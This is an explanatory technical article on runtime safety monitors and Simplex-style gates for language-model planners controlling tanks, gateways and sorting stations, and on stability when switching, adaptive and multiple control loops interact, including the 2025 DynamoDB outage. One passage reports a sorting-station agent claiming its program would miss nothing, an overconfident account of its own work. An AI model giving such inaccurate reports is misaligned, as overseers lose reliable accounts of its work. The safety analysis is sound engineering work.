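A water tank makes the calculation simple. Suppose that the tank overflows at $H = 1{,}000$ millimetres, and that the level rises by at most $r = 5$ millimetres per second when the inlet valve is fully open and nothing is draining. The valve takes $d = 8$ seconds to close, and in the worst case water enters at the full rate until it has closed. The level can then rise by $rd = 40$ millimetres after the command, so the highest recoverable level is

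$$H - rd = 1{,}000 - 40 = 960$$

The monitor must act below this level because it checks the tank only every $T = 2$ seconds. If the level is 959 and the monitor waits, the level may be 969 at the next check, which is too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the sensor may also read up to $e = 10$ millimetres too low, the monitor should close the valve whenever the reading exceeds

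$$L = H - r(d + T) - e = 1{,}000 - 50 - 10 = 940$$

In the worst case, the sensor reads 940 when the true level is 950, so the monitor leaves the valve open. Two seconds later the level is 960, and the monitor sends the command to close. The valve finishes closing eight seconds after that, when the water is exactly at the brim. A real design would add a further margin.

| Change to the example | Close the valve above |
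|---|---|
| None | 940 mm |
| The monitor checks every 10 seconds | 900 mm |
| The pump is twice as strong | 890 mm |
| The valve takes 60 seconds to close | 680 mm |

The formula doesn't depend on the planner, so the threshold would still be 940 if the planner gave random answers or took 34 seconds to reply, as the language models on the real heaters did. This holds only if the monitor runs on its own schedule. If closing the valve had to wait for a planner that takes 2.5 seconds, the threshold would fall by another 12.5 millimetres.

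The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the reading fell to 940, the planner could immediately reopen the valve, and the two would keep reversing each other. A lower release level, such as 900, gives the monitor hysteresis. Auto GCAS similarly keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

The guarantee fails if the monitor or the simple controller stops working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the monitor leaves the equipment unprotected. Sha and colleagues reduced some of these risks by routing the new software's commands through the trusted component. They could also give that component priority on the processor so that a runaway planner could not delay it.

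### Ten defences and a strict gate

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, apply the compromise to gateways, the small computers that connect sensors and other devices to a wider network. Their system, ASPO, chooses from a catalogue of ten defences. In their worked example, an attacker floods a gateway with 3,250 packets of data per second:

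1. Language-model agents read a summary of the attack and propose four defences, then drop one as unsuitable.
2. An ordinary program scores the possible sets of the remaining defences. It picks the best set that has no conflicts and fits the limits on processor time, memory, delay and energy. Blocking the attackers' addresses scores 1.84 alone and 4.27 together with isolating suspicious traffic, so the program picks the pair.
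3. Fixed rules put the isolation first.
4. Another agent writes the plan, which must pass a fixed gate and an auditing agent.
5. The plan passes and the gateway carries it out. If it had failed, the gateway would have used a simple default, such as limiting the rate of traffic.

The decision took 21.8 seconds, long enough for about 71,000 packets to arrive.

The researchers tested ASPO on recorded attacks, in one run of 500 decisions and another of 1,000:

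| | 500 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that the gate rejected | 496 | 995 |
| Plans that the gateway carried out | 4 | 5 |
| Violations listed as reasons for rejection | 22 | 40 |

Jamshidi and colleagues report that 100% of the sets of defences that ASPO activated were free of conflicts. The gate guarantees this result by rejecting any plan with a conflict, so a program that picked defences at random would also score 100%. The figure therefore doesn't show that the choices were good. The researchers told the system which kind of attack it faced, and they didn't measure how much of each attack the chosen defences stopped. They acknowledge that the system may permit suboptimal choices.

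The paper cites the rejections as proof that the gate enforces its limits. But the optimiser had excluded conflicts and excessive resource use before the agent wrote the plan, so most plans should have passed. The listed violations account for at most 22 of the 496 rejections in the shorter run. The paper reports a 30% approval rate for plans with two defences in that run, and the confidence interval implies more than 100 such plans. That would mean about 30 approvals rather than four.

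The language models can't improve the optimiser's score, because they only shorten the list of defences it chooses from, and the best set from a shorter list can't score higher than the best set from the full one. Ten defences form only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets, which a small computer could score almost instantly. The models could still help if they used relevant information that the score leaves out, but the experiment had no way of detecting this.

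### Testing a drain on a forecast

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast as the check. Its Neuro-Agentic Loop monitors the level of one tank, using data from an experimental water-treatment plant. A forecasting model, TimesFM, predicts the next 24 readings. If the predicted peak exceeds 1,000 millimetres, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proposes three ways to drain the tank. Fixed rules reject any proposal that would add water, drain more than 60 millimetres per step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps.

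The program then estimates the effect of each remaining proposal. With $\hat y_t$ as the forecast at step $t$, counting from zero, $\mu$ as the change per step (a negative number) and $\delta$ as the number of steps, the new forecast is

$$\hat y'_t = \hat y_t + \mu \min(t+1,\, \delta)$$

For example, draining 40 millimetres per step for ten steps lowers the first value by 40 and every value from the tenth onward by 400. The program chooses the proposal with the lowest peak.

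The researchers ran 15 trials with artificial attacks. They compared TimesFM with two other neural-network forecasters, LSTM and TCN, which used the same intervention procedure. They counted a breach as prevented if the new forecast stayed below 1,000 millimetres.

| Forecaster | Trials with a predicted breach | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, in the Neuro-Agentic Loop | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
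| TCN | 6 | 2 |

The Loop prevented breaches in 5 of 15 trials (33%), compared with 4 (27%) for LSTM and 2 (13%) for the other system. Chance could explain its one-trial lead over LSTM, since a system with a true success rate of one third would succeed in four or fewer of 15 trials about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the Loop's success rate is 12% to 62%.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't help much, because each system is scored on its own forecast, without a real or simulated plant to check what the water would have done. In the tenth trial, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 millimetres, and the Loop was credited with lowering it to 903. The other two forecasters predicted peaks below 965 and took no action. If they were right, the Loop drained the tank unnecessarily. Ten of the 15 attacks also represented a biased or noisy sensor, so the true level might not have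 been rising in those cases.

The comparison doesn't test the language model either. Under the formula, draining faster or longer never raises the forecast, so the best permitted action is always to drain 60 millimetres per step for all 24 steps. A fixed rule that did this would score at least as well as any language model. A language model might find a gentler drain that causes less wear, but the program doesn't account for wear when it chooses.

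The Loop takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to decide, which is fast enough for many tanks. Its response to bad proposals is a bigger problem. If none of the three proposals passes the check and improves the forecast, the system only keeps monitoring, although it has just predicted an overflow. In a Simplex design, a trusted controller would then stop the inflow or open the drain.

### Keeping the model out of physical actions

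Liu and colleagues' agents write the sorting station's control program in advance, which avoids the need to check a language model's answers while the machine runs. In the trial with a camera, the program stops the conveyor when an item reaches the first sensor, opens a record for the item and has a separate inspection program analyse five images. It adds the result to the record and, if its conditions are met, restarts the conveyor. When an item reaches the second sensor, by the robot arm, the program takes the oldest record from its queue and applies the sorting rule. In one version, the arm picks up cubes and lets everything else pass.

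This moves most of the checking to before installation, when delays do less harm, but engineers have to repeat it after every revision. When the agents changed the program from sorting every item to picking out cubes, they also changed how it called the robot. The earlier version kept reading its sensors while the arm moved, and the later one waited for the arm to finish. The records contain no reason for this change. Liu and colleagues report no success rates for their trials.

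### Dangers that the check leaves out

A check depends on an accurate model of the danger. Suppose the example tank gets a stronger pump, so the level can rise by 6 millimetres per second instead of 5, but nobody updates the monitor. In the worst case, the level rises from 950 to 1,010 millimetres in the ten seconds before the valve has closed, and the tank overflows even though the monitor worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Designers can allow for a range of possible behaviour, but the wider the range, the earlier the monitor must act. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that their drain formula leaves out changes in the inflow, pressure effects in the pipes and sensor delays.

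One of the sorting-station agents made a similar mistake. While the camera's images were being analysed, the program could not read its sensors. The agent reported that the program would miss nothing because it had already commanded the conveyor to stop. The agent had verified that the code sent this command first, but a conveyor takes time to stop, and an item could pass a sensor in the meantime.

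### Permitted actions that are wrong for the moment

In the Neuro-Agentic Loop's fourth trial, the forecast peak was 1,105 millimetres. The program chose a slow drain that lowered the forecast only to 1,076, still well above the limit. The action passed the check because it was within the permitted range and better than doing nothing. In the same trial, emergency drains lowered the other two forecasts by 57 and 50 millimetres.

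The sorting station could make a subtler mistake. If someone lifted an item off the conveyor between the camera and the robot, the program as described would apply the missing item's record to the next item, and every item after that would also get the wrong record. Each robot movement would be permitted and safe, but the items would end up in the wrong places.

The protective action can also be wrong. Pulling up sharply saves an aircraft that is diving towards a mountain, but it would be dangerous during refuelling in the air. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The system must not activate during refuelling or landing, at very low speeds, or when a component it depends on has failed. A water tank monitor needs similar exceptions if, for example, running dry would damage a boiler downstream.

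### Harm that builds up over many actions

Suppose a checker lets a planner shut down up to 10% of a service's running servers at a time. If the planner shuts down the full 10% ten times, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the servers are left. Each step was within the limit, but together they may leave too few servers to handle the next burst of traffic.

The checker can prevent this if it tracks the right quantity. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a spacecraft has to keep its distance from another. The state that the monitor protects includes the remaining fuel, because a series of harmless manoeuvres could use up the fuel needed to avoid a collision.

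Veeraragavan and Nygård (2025), in *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?*, propose a similar limit for computations on data from several institutions, such as hospitals. Each published result may reveal a little about individual patients. Their design keeps a running total of this privacy loss and aborts the job if it exceeds a limit. They describe scenarios but report no experiments. The method also depends on someone recognising in advance that a quantity matters. For example, a checker that tracks only fuel won't detect that the same manoeuvres are wearing out a thruster.

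### When the check is too strict

A stricter check reduces some of these risks but allows the planner fewer actions. With the valve that takes 60 seconds to close, the planner can't use the top third of the tank. If the monitor intervenes most of the time, the simple controller is effectively running the plant, and the owner gains little from the planner.

In 1995, the designers of Auto GCAS studied how late the system could begin a rescue. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a rescue a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false rescue would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

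A monitor can often permit more if it recalculates the recoverable region as conditions change, but this takes computing power. A monitor that uses a region calculated in advance needs less computing power at runtime but is usually more cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) still treats this trade-off as a central problem for Simplex designs.

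A strict check can also make it hard to tell whether the planner contributes anything. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose repairs and resource changes for programs that move and process data, and fixed policies validate every proposal. Compared with a baseline of fixed settings and human repairs, the system recovered from failures up to 45% faster and cost about 25% less to run. Switching between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly changed the wording and the delay, not how the system behaved. The researchers consider this an advantage because companies can choose whichever model suits them. It may also mean that the policies left so few options that a short list of rules would have chosen the same actions. The experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't test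 a rule-based planner and the baseline had ordinary autoscaling turned off.

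## Do these loops stay stable when they switch, learn and meet one another?

A checker that approves actions one at a time can miss a failure caused by their order and timing. A supervisor that chooses only sound controllers can still make a system unstable by switching between them too often. Several sound loops can also destabilize a system they share.

### Two stable modes, one unstable system

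Suppose that a supervisor can run a system in mode A or mode B. The state is a pair of numbers, such as the distances of latency and queue length from their targets, and each step multiplies it by the matrix of the current mode:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so either mode alone brings the state to zero, although the state can grow first. At each step, mode A halves both numbers and adds twice the old second number to the first. Starting from (0, 1), it produces (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.13), (1, 0.06) and (0.63, 0.03). Mode B does the same with the two numbers swapped.

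If the supervisor changes mode at every step, it always switches while one number is large, and the next mode adds that number to the other. The state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). It grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps, so after 20 steps the second number is about three million.

Staying longer in each mode lets the growth die away. After $n$ steps in mode A, the first number includes $4n/2^n$ times the original second number. This factor is 2 after one or two steps, 1 after four, and 0.625 after five.

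| Steps in each mode | Growth over one full cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 | Grows very fast |
| 2 | 4.12 | Grows fast |
| 3 | 2.28 | Grows |
| 4 | 1.008 | Grows slowly |
| 5 | 0.39 | Settles |

The dwell time is the minimum time the supervisor must stay in a mode before switching again. Five steps are enough for stability here, even if the supervisor switches irregularly, because any stay of five steps or more shrinks the state to at most 63% of its length at the start of the stay.

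### How long to wait

*Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the general idea in terms of energy. Each switch can inject energy into the system, and slow switching gives the stable modes time to dissipate it. Let $V$ be a measure of energy that falls at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every mode, and suppose that a switch can multiply it by at most $\nu$. After time $T$ and $N$ switches,

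$$V(T) \le \nu^N e^{-\gamma T}\, V(0)$$

The supervisor doesn't have to wait equally long every time. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allowed occasional bursts by limiting the number of switches in any period of length $T$:

$$N \le N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau_a}$$

Here $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ is the allowance for bursts of switching. If $\tau_a$ is ten minutes and $N_0$ is 3, the supervisor may switch up to nine times in an hour. Combining the two inequalities shows that the energy dies away if $\tau_a > \ln\nu/\gamma$. Hespanha and Morse proved that switching among any compact family of linear systems that are all stable with a common margin preserves stability if the average dwell time is long enough, whatever the value of $N_0$. For nonlinear systems, *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with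 Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a dwell time that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum is too short to guarantee it as an average.

These results assume that all modes have the same resting point. A supervisor that lowers a web server's connection limit in degraded mode breaks this assumption, because the server then settles at a different load. In the linear case, slow switching still keeps the system's state within bounds, but it may keep moving between the resting points.

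A fixed wait can also do harm. If the supervisor has picked the wrong controller for a nonlinear system, the state may grow without limit before the wait is over. Hespanha and Morse therefore analysed a supervisor that uses hysteresis instead of a timer. It keeps an error score for each of $m$ controllers, based on how well the matching model predicts the system, and switches only when the current controller's score is at least $1+h$ times the lowest. If the supervisor discounts old errors at a rate of $2\lambda$, the average dwell time is at least

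$$\tau_a = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m}$$

With three controllers, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ per minute, this is 11.6 minutes. A larger gap between the scores or a longer memory slows switching. The proof covers noisy measurements, which may keep the supervisor switching indefinitely.

### Five levels of authority

A language-model agent may do more than switch between controllers. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) classify agents into levels by what they may change while the system runs. They call the authority to make these changes "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy. A thermostat is autonomous because it runs without help, but it has no agency because it can't change its own rule. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. The last column gives illustrative examples.

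| Level | What the agent may change | What this adds to the dynamics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed law, perhaps with a delay | Thermostat |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | Behaviour that varies over time | DB2's memory tuner, which re-estimates its model |
| 3 | Which controller, strategy or tool to use | Switching | Supervisor that selects a controller for each operating state |
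| 4 | How the parts of the control system connect | Changes of structure, with new internal states and delays | Manager that inserts a forecasting program into the loop |
| 5 | Its goals and the design itself | Objectives that change during operation | Agent that rewrites its own targets |

Engineers have long had methods for analysing each of these effects separately. Eslami and Yu's main point is that the effects use up the same margin of stability. Their first theorem covers an agent that both adapts and switches, under three assumptions:

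1. The parameters stay within a bounded range. In every mode, the energy falls at a rate of at least $\gamma$ while the parameters are held still.
2. The parameters change at a speed of at most $\rho$, which can add at most $L_\theta\rho$ to the energy's rate of growth.
3. A switch multiplies the energy by at most $\nu$.

The managed system then returns to rest if $\gamma > L_\theta\rho$ and the average dwell time satisfies

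$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\rho}$$

Faster adaptation therefore requires slower switching. Delay has a similar effect. The delays from sensing, reasoning, calling tools and choosing a mode add up to at most $\bar\tau$, and they reduce the margin by $\beta\bar\tau$, where $\beta$ measures the system's sensitivity to delay. With changes of structure and goals included, the condition becomes

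$$L_\theta\rho + \beta\bar\tau + L_d\eta + \frac{\ln\nu_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{\ln\nu_2}{\tau_2} < \gamma$$

The term $L_d\eta$ is the stability lost by changing goals and designs. The two fractions are the stability lost by switching controllers and by rearranging the control system, each with its own $\nu$ and average dwell time. Eslami and Yu call this a "stability budget".

Suppose, for example, the energy falls by about 10% a minute ($\gamma = 0.1$) and a switch can triple it. The agent doesn't change its goals or structure.

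| What the agent does | Margin left per minute | Least average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, with no adaptation or delay | 0.10 | 11 minutes |
| Also adapts, at a cost of 0.05 | 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| Also answers late, at a cost of 0.03 | 0.02 | 55 minutes |

If slower answers raised the loss from delay to 0.05, the margin would fall to zero and no waiting time would satisfy the condition. The system might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

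The theorem behind the full budget is flawed as printed because two of its assumptions conflict unless the controller's parameters are zero. One keeps the energy above a fixed multiple of the squared size of everything in the loop, including those parameters. The other makes the energy fall to zero while the parameters stay constant. The proof works if the energy measures only the managed system and the agent's memory. The budget then guarantees that these two settle, but the parameters and goals need separate limits.

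The simulations also provide weak support. Eslami and Yu had a very small language model propose a rule for switching between two stable controllers when a reading crosses 0.55, and they report rapid switching and instability. But with their printed equations, the reading crosses 0.55 once, after about 0.2 time units, and the system then settles. In their second simulation, the state grew more when the agent stayed longer in a rearranged control system, so a long dwell time doesn't help if one of the modes is itself unstable.

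### What a language model does not supply

Somebody has to know or enforce a number for every term in the budget, and for a language-model agent several of these numbers are missing. One new line in the agent's memory may change its choice completely, so nobody has a useful limit on how sharply its behaviour can change. Nothing in the model enforces a gap between switches, and its answers have no guaranteed deadline.

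Eslami and Yu suggest passing the model's proposals through a deterministic filter that rejects or modifies any that change a parameter too quickly, switch too soon or fall outside the permitted set. Such a filter can enforce $\rho$ and $\tau_a$ regardless of the model's output. It can also deal with delay by replacing late answers with a default.

The filter can't supply $\gamma$ or $\nu$, which describe how the managed system responds in each mode and after each switch. Engineers can measure these for a heater, but "energy" is much harder to define for a payment service that an agent may restart, reconfigure or move to another datacentre. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify for language models and that their framework leaves out the effects of misreading text.

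A dwell time also conflicts with the need to react to emergencies. One compromise lets the supervisor enter a safe fallback mode at any time but makes it stay there for the full dwell time $\tau$. Each trip into the fallback mode and back then contains two switches and takes at least $\tau$, so the average time between switches is at least $\tau/2$. The designer can compensate by doubling $\tau$.

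Another approach is to monitor the agent's reasoning instead of proving anything about it. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the evidence an agent receives with the evidence it expected. The monitor averages the squared difference over a few steps and starts a recovery procedure, such as returning to an earlier state, if the average is too high. It was tested on 120 question-answering episodes of 30 steps each, and the paper reports that it detected instability before the task failed. "Stable" here means that the differences usually stay below a limit, which is much weaker than a proof that the system will settle. The paper also points out that an agent can be stable in this sense and still be wrong.

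### Several loops on one system

Suppose that a service is ten servers short and that each of $n$ autoscalers independently orders a fraction $K$ of the missing servers. If $e_k$ is the shortage at step $k$, then

$$e_{k+1} = (1 - nK)\,e_k$$

With $K = 1$, a single autoscaler corrects a shortage of ten servers in one step. Two autoscalers order 20 servers between them, which creates a surplus of ten. Each then removes ten, and the cycle repeats forever. Three autoscalers create a surplus of 20, then a shortage of 40. With $n$ autoscalers, the loops settle only if $nK$ is between 0 and 2, and an autoscaler can't check this condition without a count of the others. Eslami and Yu make the same point about their budget, whose terms may depend on several agents that share no information.

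Stability is harder to work out when the loops also learn. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that each agent's environment would consist largely of other agents. What one agent learns about the others goes out of date as they adapt, even if nothing else changes. Kephart and Chess wrote that there are "no guarantees of convergence" and that researchers had already observed instability in such cases, for example in a study of competing programs that learned to set prices.

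Loops can also conflict when they control different settings. Heo, Henriksson and colleagues warned in *Integrating Adaptive Components* (2007) that combining adaptation policies may create unstable or badly tuned feedback loops. Their example was a server farm with two energy-saving policies, which Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues describe in *Introduction to Control Theory* (2008). The first policy slows the processors when requests are being answered quickly, and the second turns machines on or off according to the delay. Slower processors lengthen the delay, so the second policy turns on more machines. The delay then falls, so the first policy slows the processors further. Together, the two policies used more energy, because many slow machines can use more than a few fast ones.

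Kubernetes has a similar problem when one autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program and another changes each copy's processor allowance. In the earlier example, four copies run at 90% with a target of 60%, so the first autoscaler would increase the number of copies to six. If each copy's allowance is one core, the second would raise it to 1.5 cores. Either change alone would reserve six cores and meet the target. If both happen at once, the program reserves nine cores and uses only 40% of them, so at least one change has to be undone. Changing the allowance often means restarting the copies, which can interrupt users, as *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* points out. The survey *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) still lists arbitration between such autoscalers as future work.

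### Two programs share a 5G base station

Open RAN is a set of mobile network standards that lets an operator install control programs from different suppliers in one network. The standards require suppliers to train and validate learned programs before release, but *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) notes that validated programs can still conflict when they run together.

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested two conflicting programs on real 5G radio equipment with three phones. Both programs set how much of a base station's capacity went to a priority group of phones. The first program averaged the group's share of all phones with an equal split between the two groups. The second always used the equal split. With one phone in each group, both gave the priority group 50%. When a third phone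 joined that group, the first program's answer became

$$\frac{2/3 + 1/2}{2} = 58\%$$

while the second program's stayed at 50%. Each program ran every ten seconds and overwrote the other's value. In one run, a phone's download speed swung by a factor of more than two, although the programs' answers differed by only eight percentage points.

The researchers then added a component that intercepted the commands and rejected the second program's whenever they conflicted with the first's. Over ten runs of each kind, the average standard deviation of download speed fell 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. The average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The drawback is that the component overrides the second program's goal of equal shares in every conflict.

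This rule handles only direct conflicts, in which two programs change the same setting. *PACIFISTA* (2024) also looks for indirect conflicts by profiling each program before installation and scoring how badly pairs would interfere. The operator sets a tolerance, and the system blocks pairs that score above it. At a tolerance of 0.25, it allowed one program to run with just one other, and that pairing lowered a data service's throughput by at most 16%. It blocked another pairing that would have lowered throughput by about 32%. A tolerance of 0.5 allowed more combinations, so the operator must choose between more functions and less interference. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still calls such conflicts a critical issue for the industry.

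### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, customers in northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that manages the service's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Without an entry for the database's name, a program can't find a machine to connect to.

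A component called the Planner monitors the machines that receive traffic and regularly writes a new plan for the address records. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one location fails. The failure took six steps:

1. The first Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it.
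2. It fell far behind. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained why in a conference talk that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor needs a lock before it can update an address, and this one failed to get the lock several times in a row, waiting after each attempt.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many more plans. A second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began to delete very old plans.
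4. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan to the main address. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped the old plan from replacing the newer one.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and every network address for the service disappeared.
6. The missing plan left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

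They restored the records at 2:25 a.m., after more than two and a half hours. No language model was involved, and each component followed fixed rules. The result depended on the timing of the steps, so ordinary tests could easily miss the fault. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the sequence. A mathematical model built after the outage showed that the original design had been correct, but the code had since diverged from it in small ways.

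Other loops then prolonged the disruption. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew its connection with a large number of them at once. Each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue, which made the queue longer. Engineers broke this positive feedback by limiting incoming work and restarting the management system.

Later that morning, a health checker began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The servers failed one check and passed the next, so the system repeatedly removed them from service and put them back. The switching overloaded the checker, which delayed further checks and caused the system to take more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

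### Keeping loops out of each other's way

Giving every setting a single owner prevents direct conflicts. Kephart and Chess's design has one autonomic manager for each element. A single owner would have stopped the two 5G programs from overwriting each other, but it would not have prevented the conflict in the server farm, where each policy had its own setting. A single owner can also fail, which is why Amazon ran three Enactors. When several copies must share a setting, each needs to check, at the moment it writes, that its information is still current. If the first Enactor had repeated its check when it wrote, it could have rejected the old plan.

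A common controller can deal with indirect conflicts by choosing the settings together. In the server farm, Abdelzaher and colleagues describe a method that searches for changes to processor speeds and the number of machines that together lower energy use. *No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) similarly proposed coordinating the power managers at different levels of a data centre. However, the common controller needs a model of how the settings interact, and its mistakes affect every setting.

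Rate limits reduce the damage from unforeseen conflicts. After the outage, Amazon planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. These measures address the failures directly, but the company's account contains no test of them. A limit can also slow a necessary response, such as when half the servers really have failed and the load balancer should quickly stop using them.

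Loops interfere less if one settles before the next acts. The layered designs described earlier put fast feedback control below a slower manager for this reason. *StatuScale* (2024) applies a similar idea to autoscaling. It first decides whether to change the number of copies, then adjusts each copy's resources, and then waits before scaling again. Kephart and Chess thought that new kinds of control might be necessary where time scales don't separate clearly. Even a layered design may not have been tested alongside other loops. *PANCS* (Edrisi, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) combines MAPE-K with predictive control and tests the result on a simulated warehouse robot, but shows only conceptually how it would fit into a larger group of adaptive systems.

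Howard discussed splitting Amazon's address updates into a slow path and a fast path. Most new plans came from changes in capacity or traffic that could safely take hours, and with fewer plans the fault would never have appeared. Only emergencies, such as moving traffic away from a failing location, need the fast path. But engineers would seldom use it, and might not discover it was broken until they needed it.
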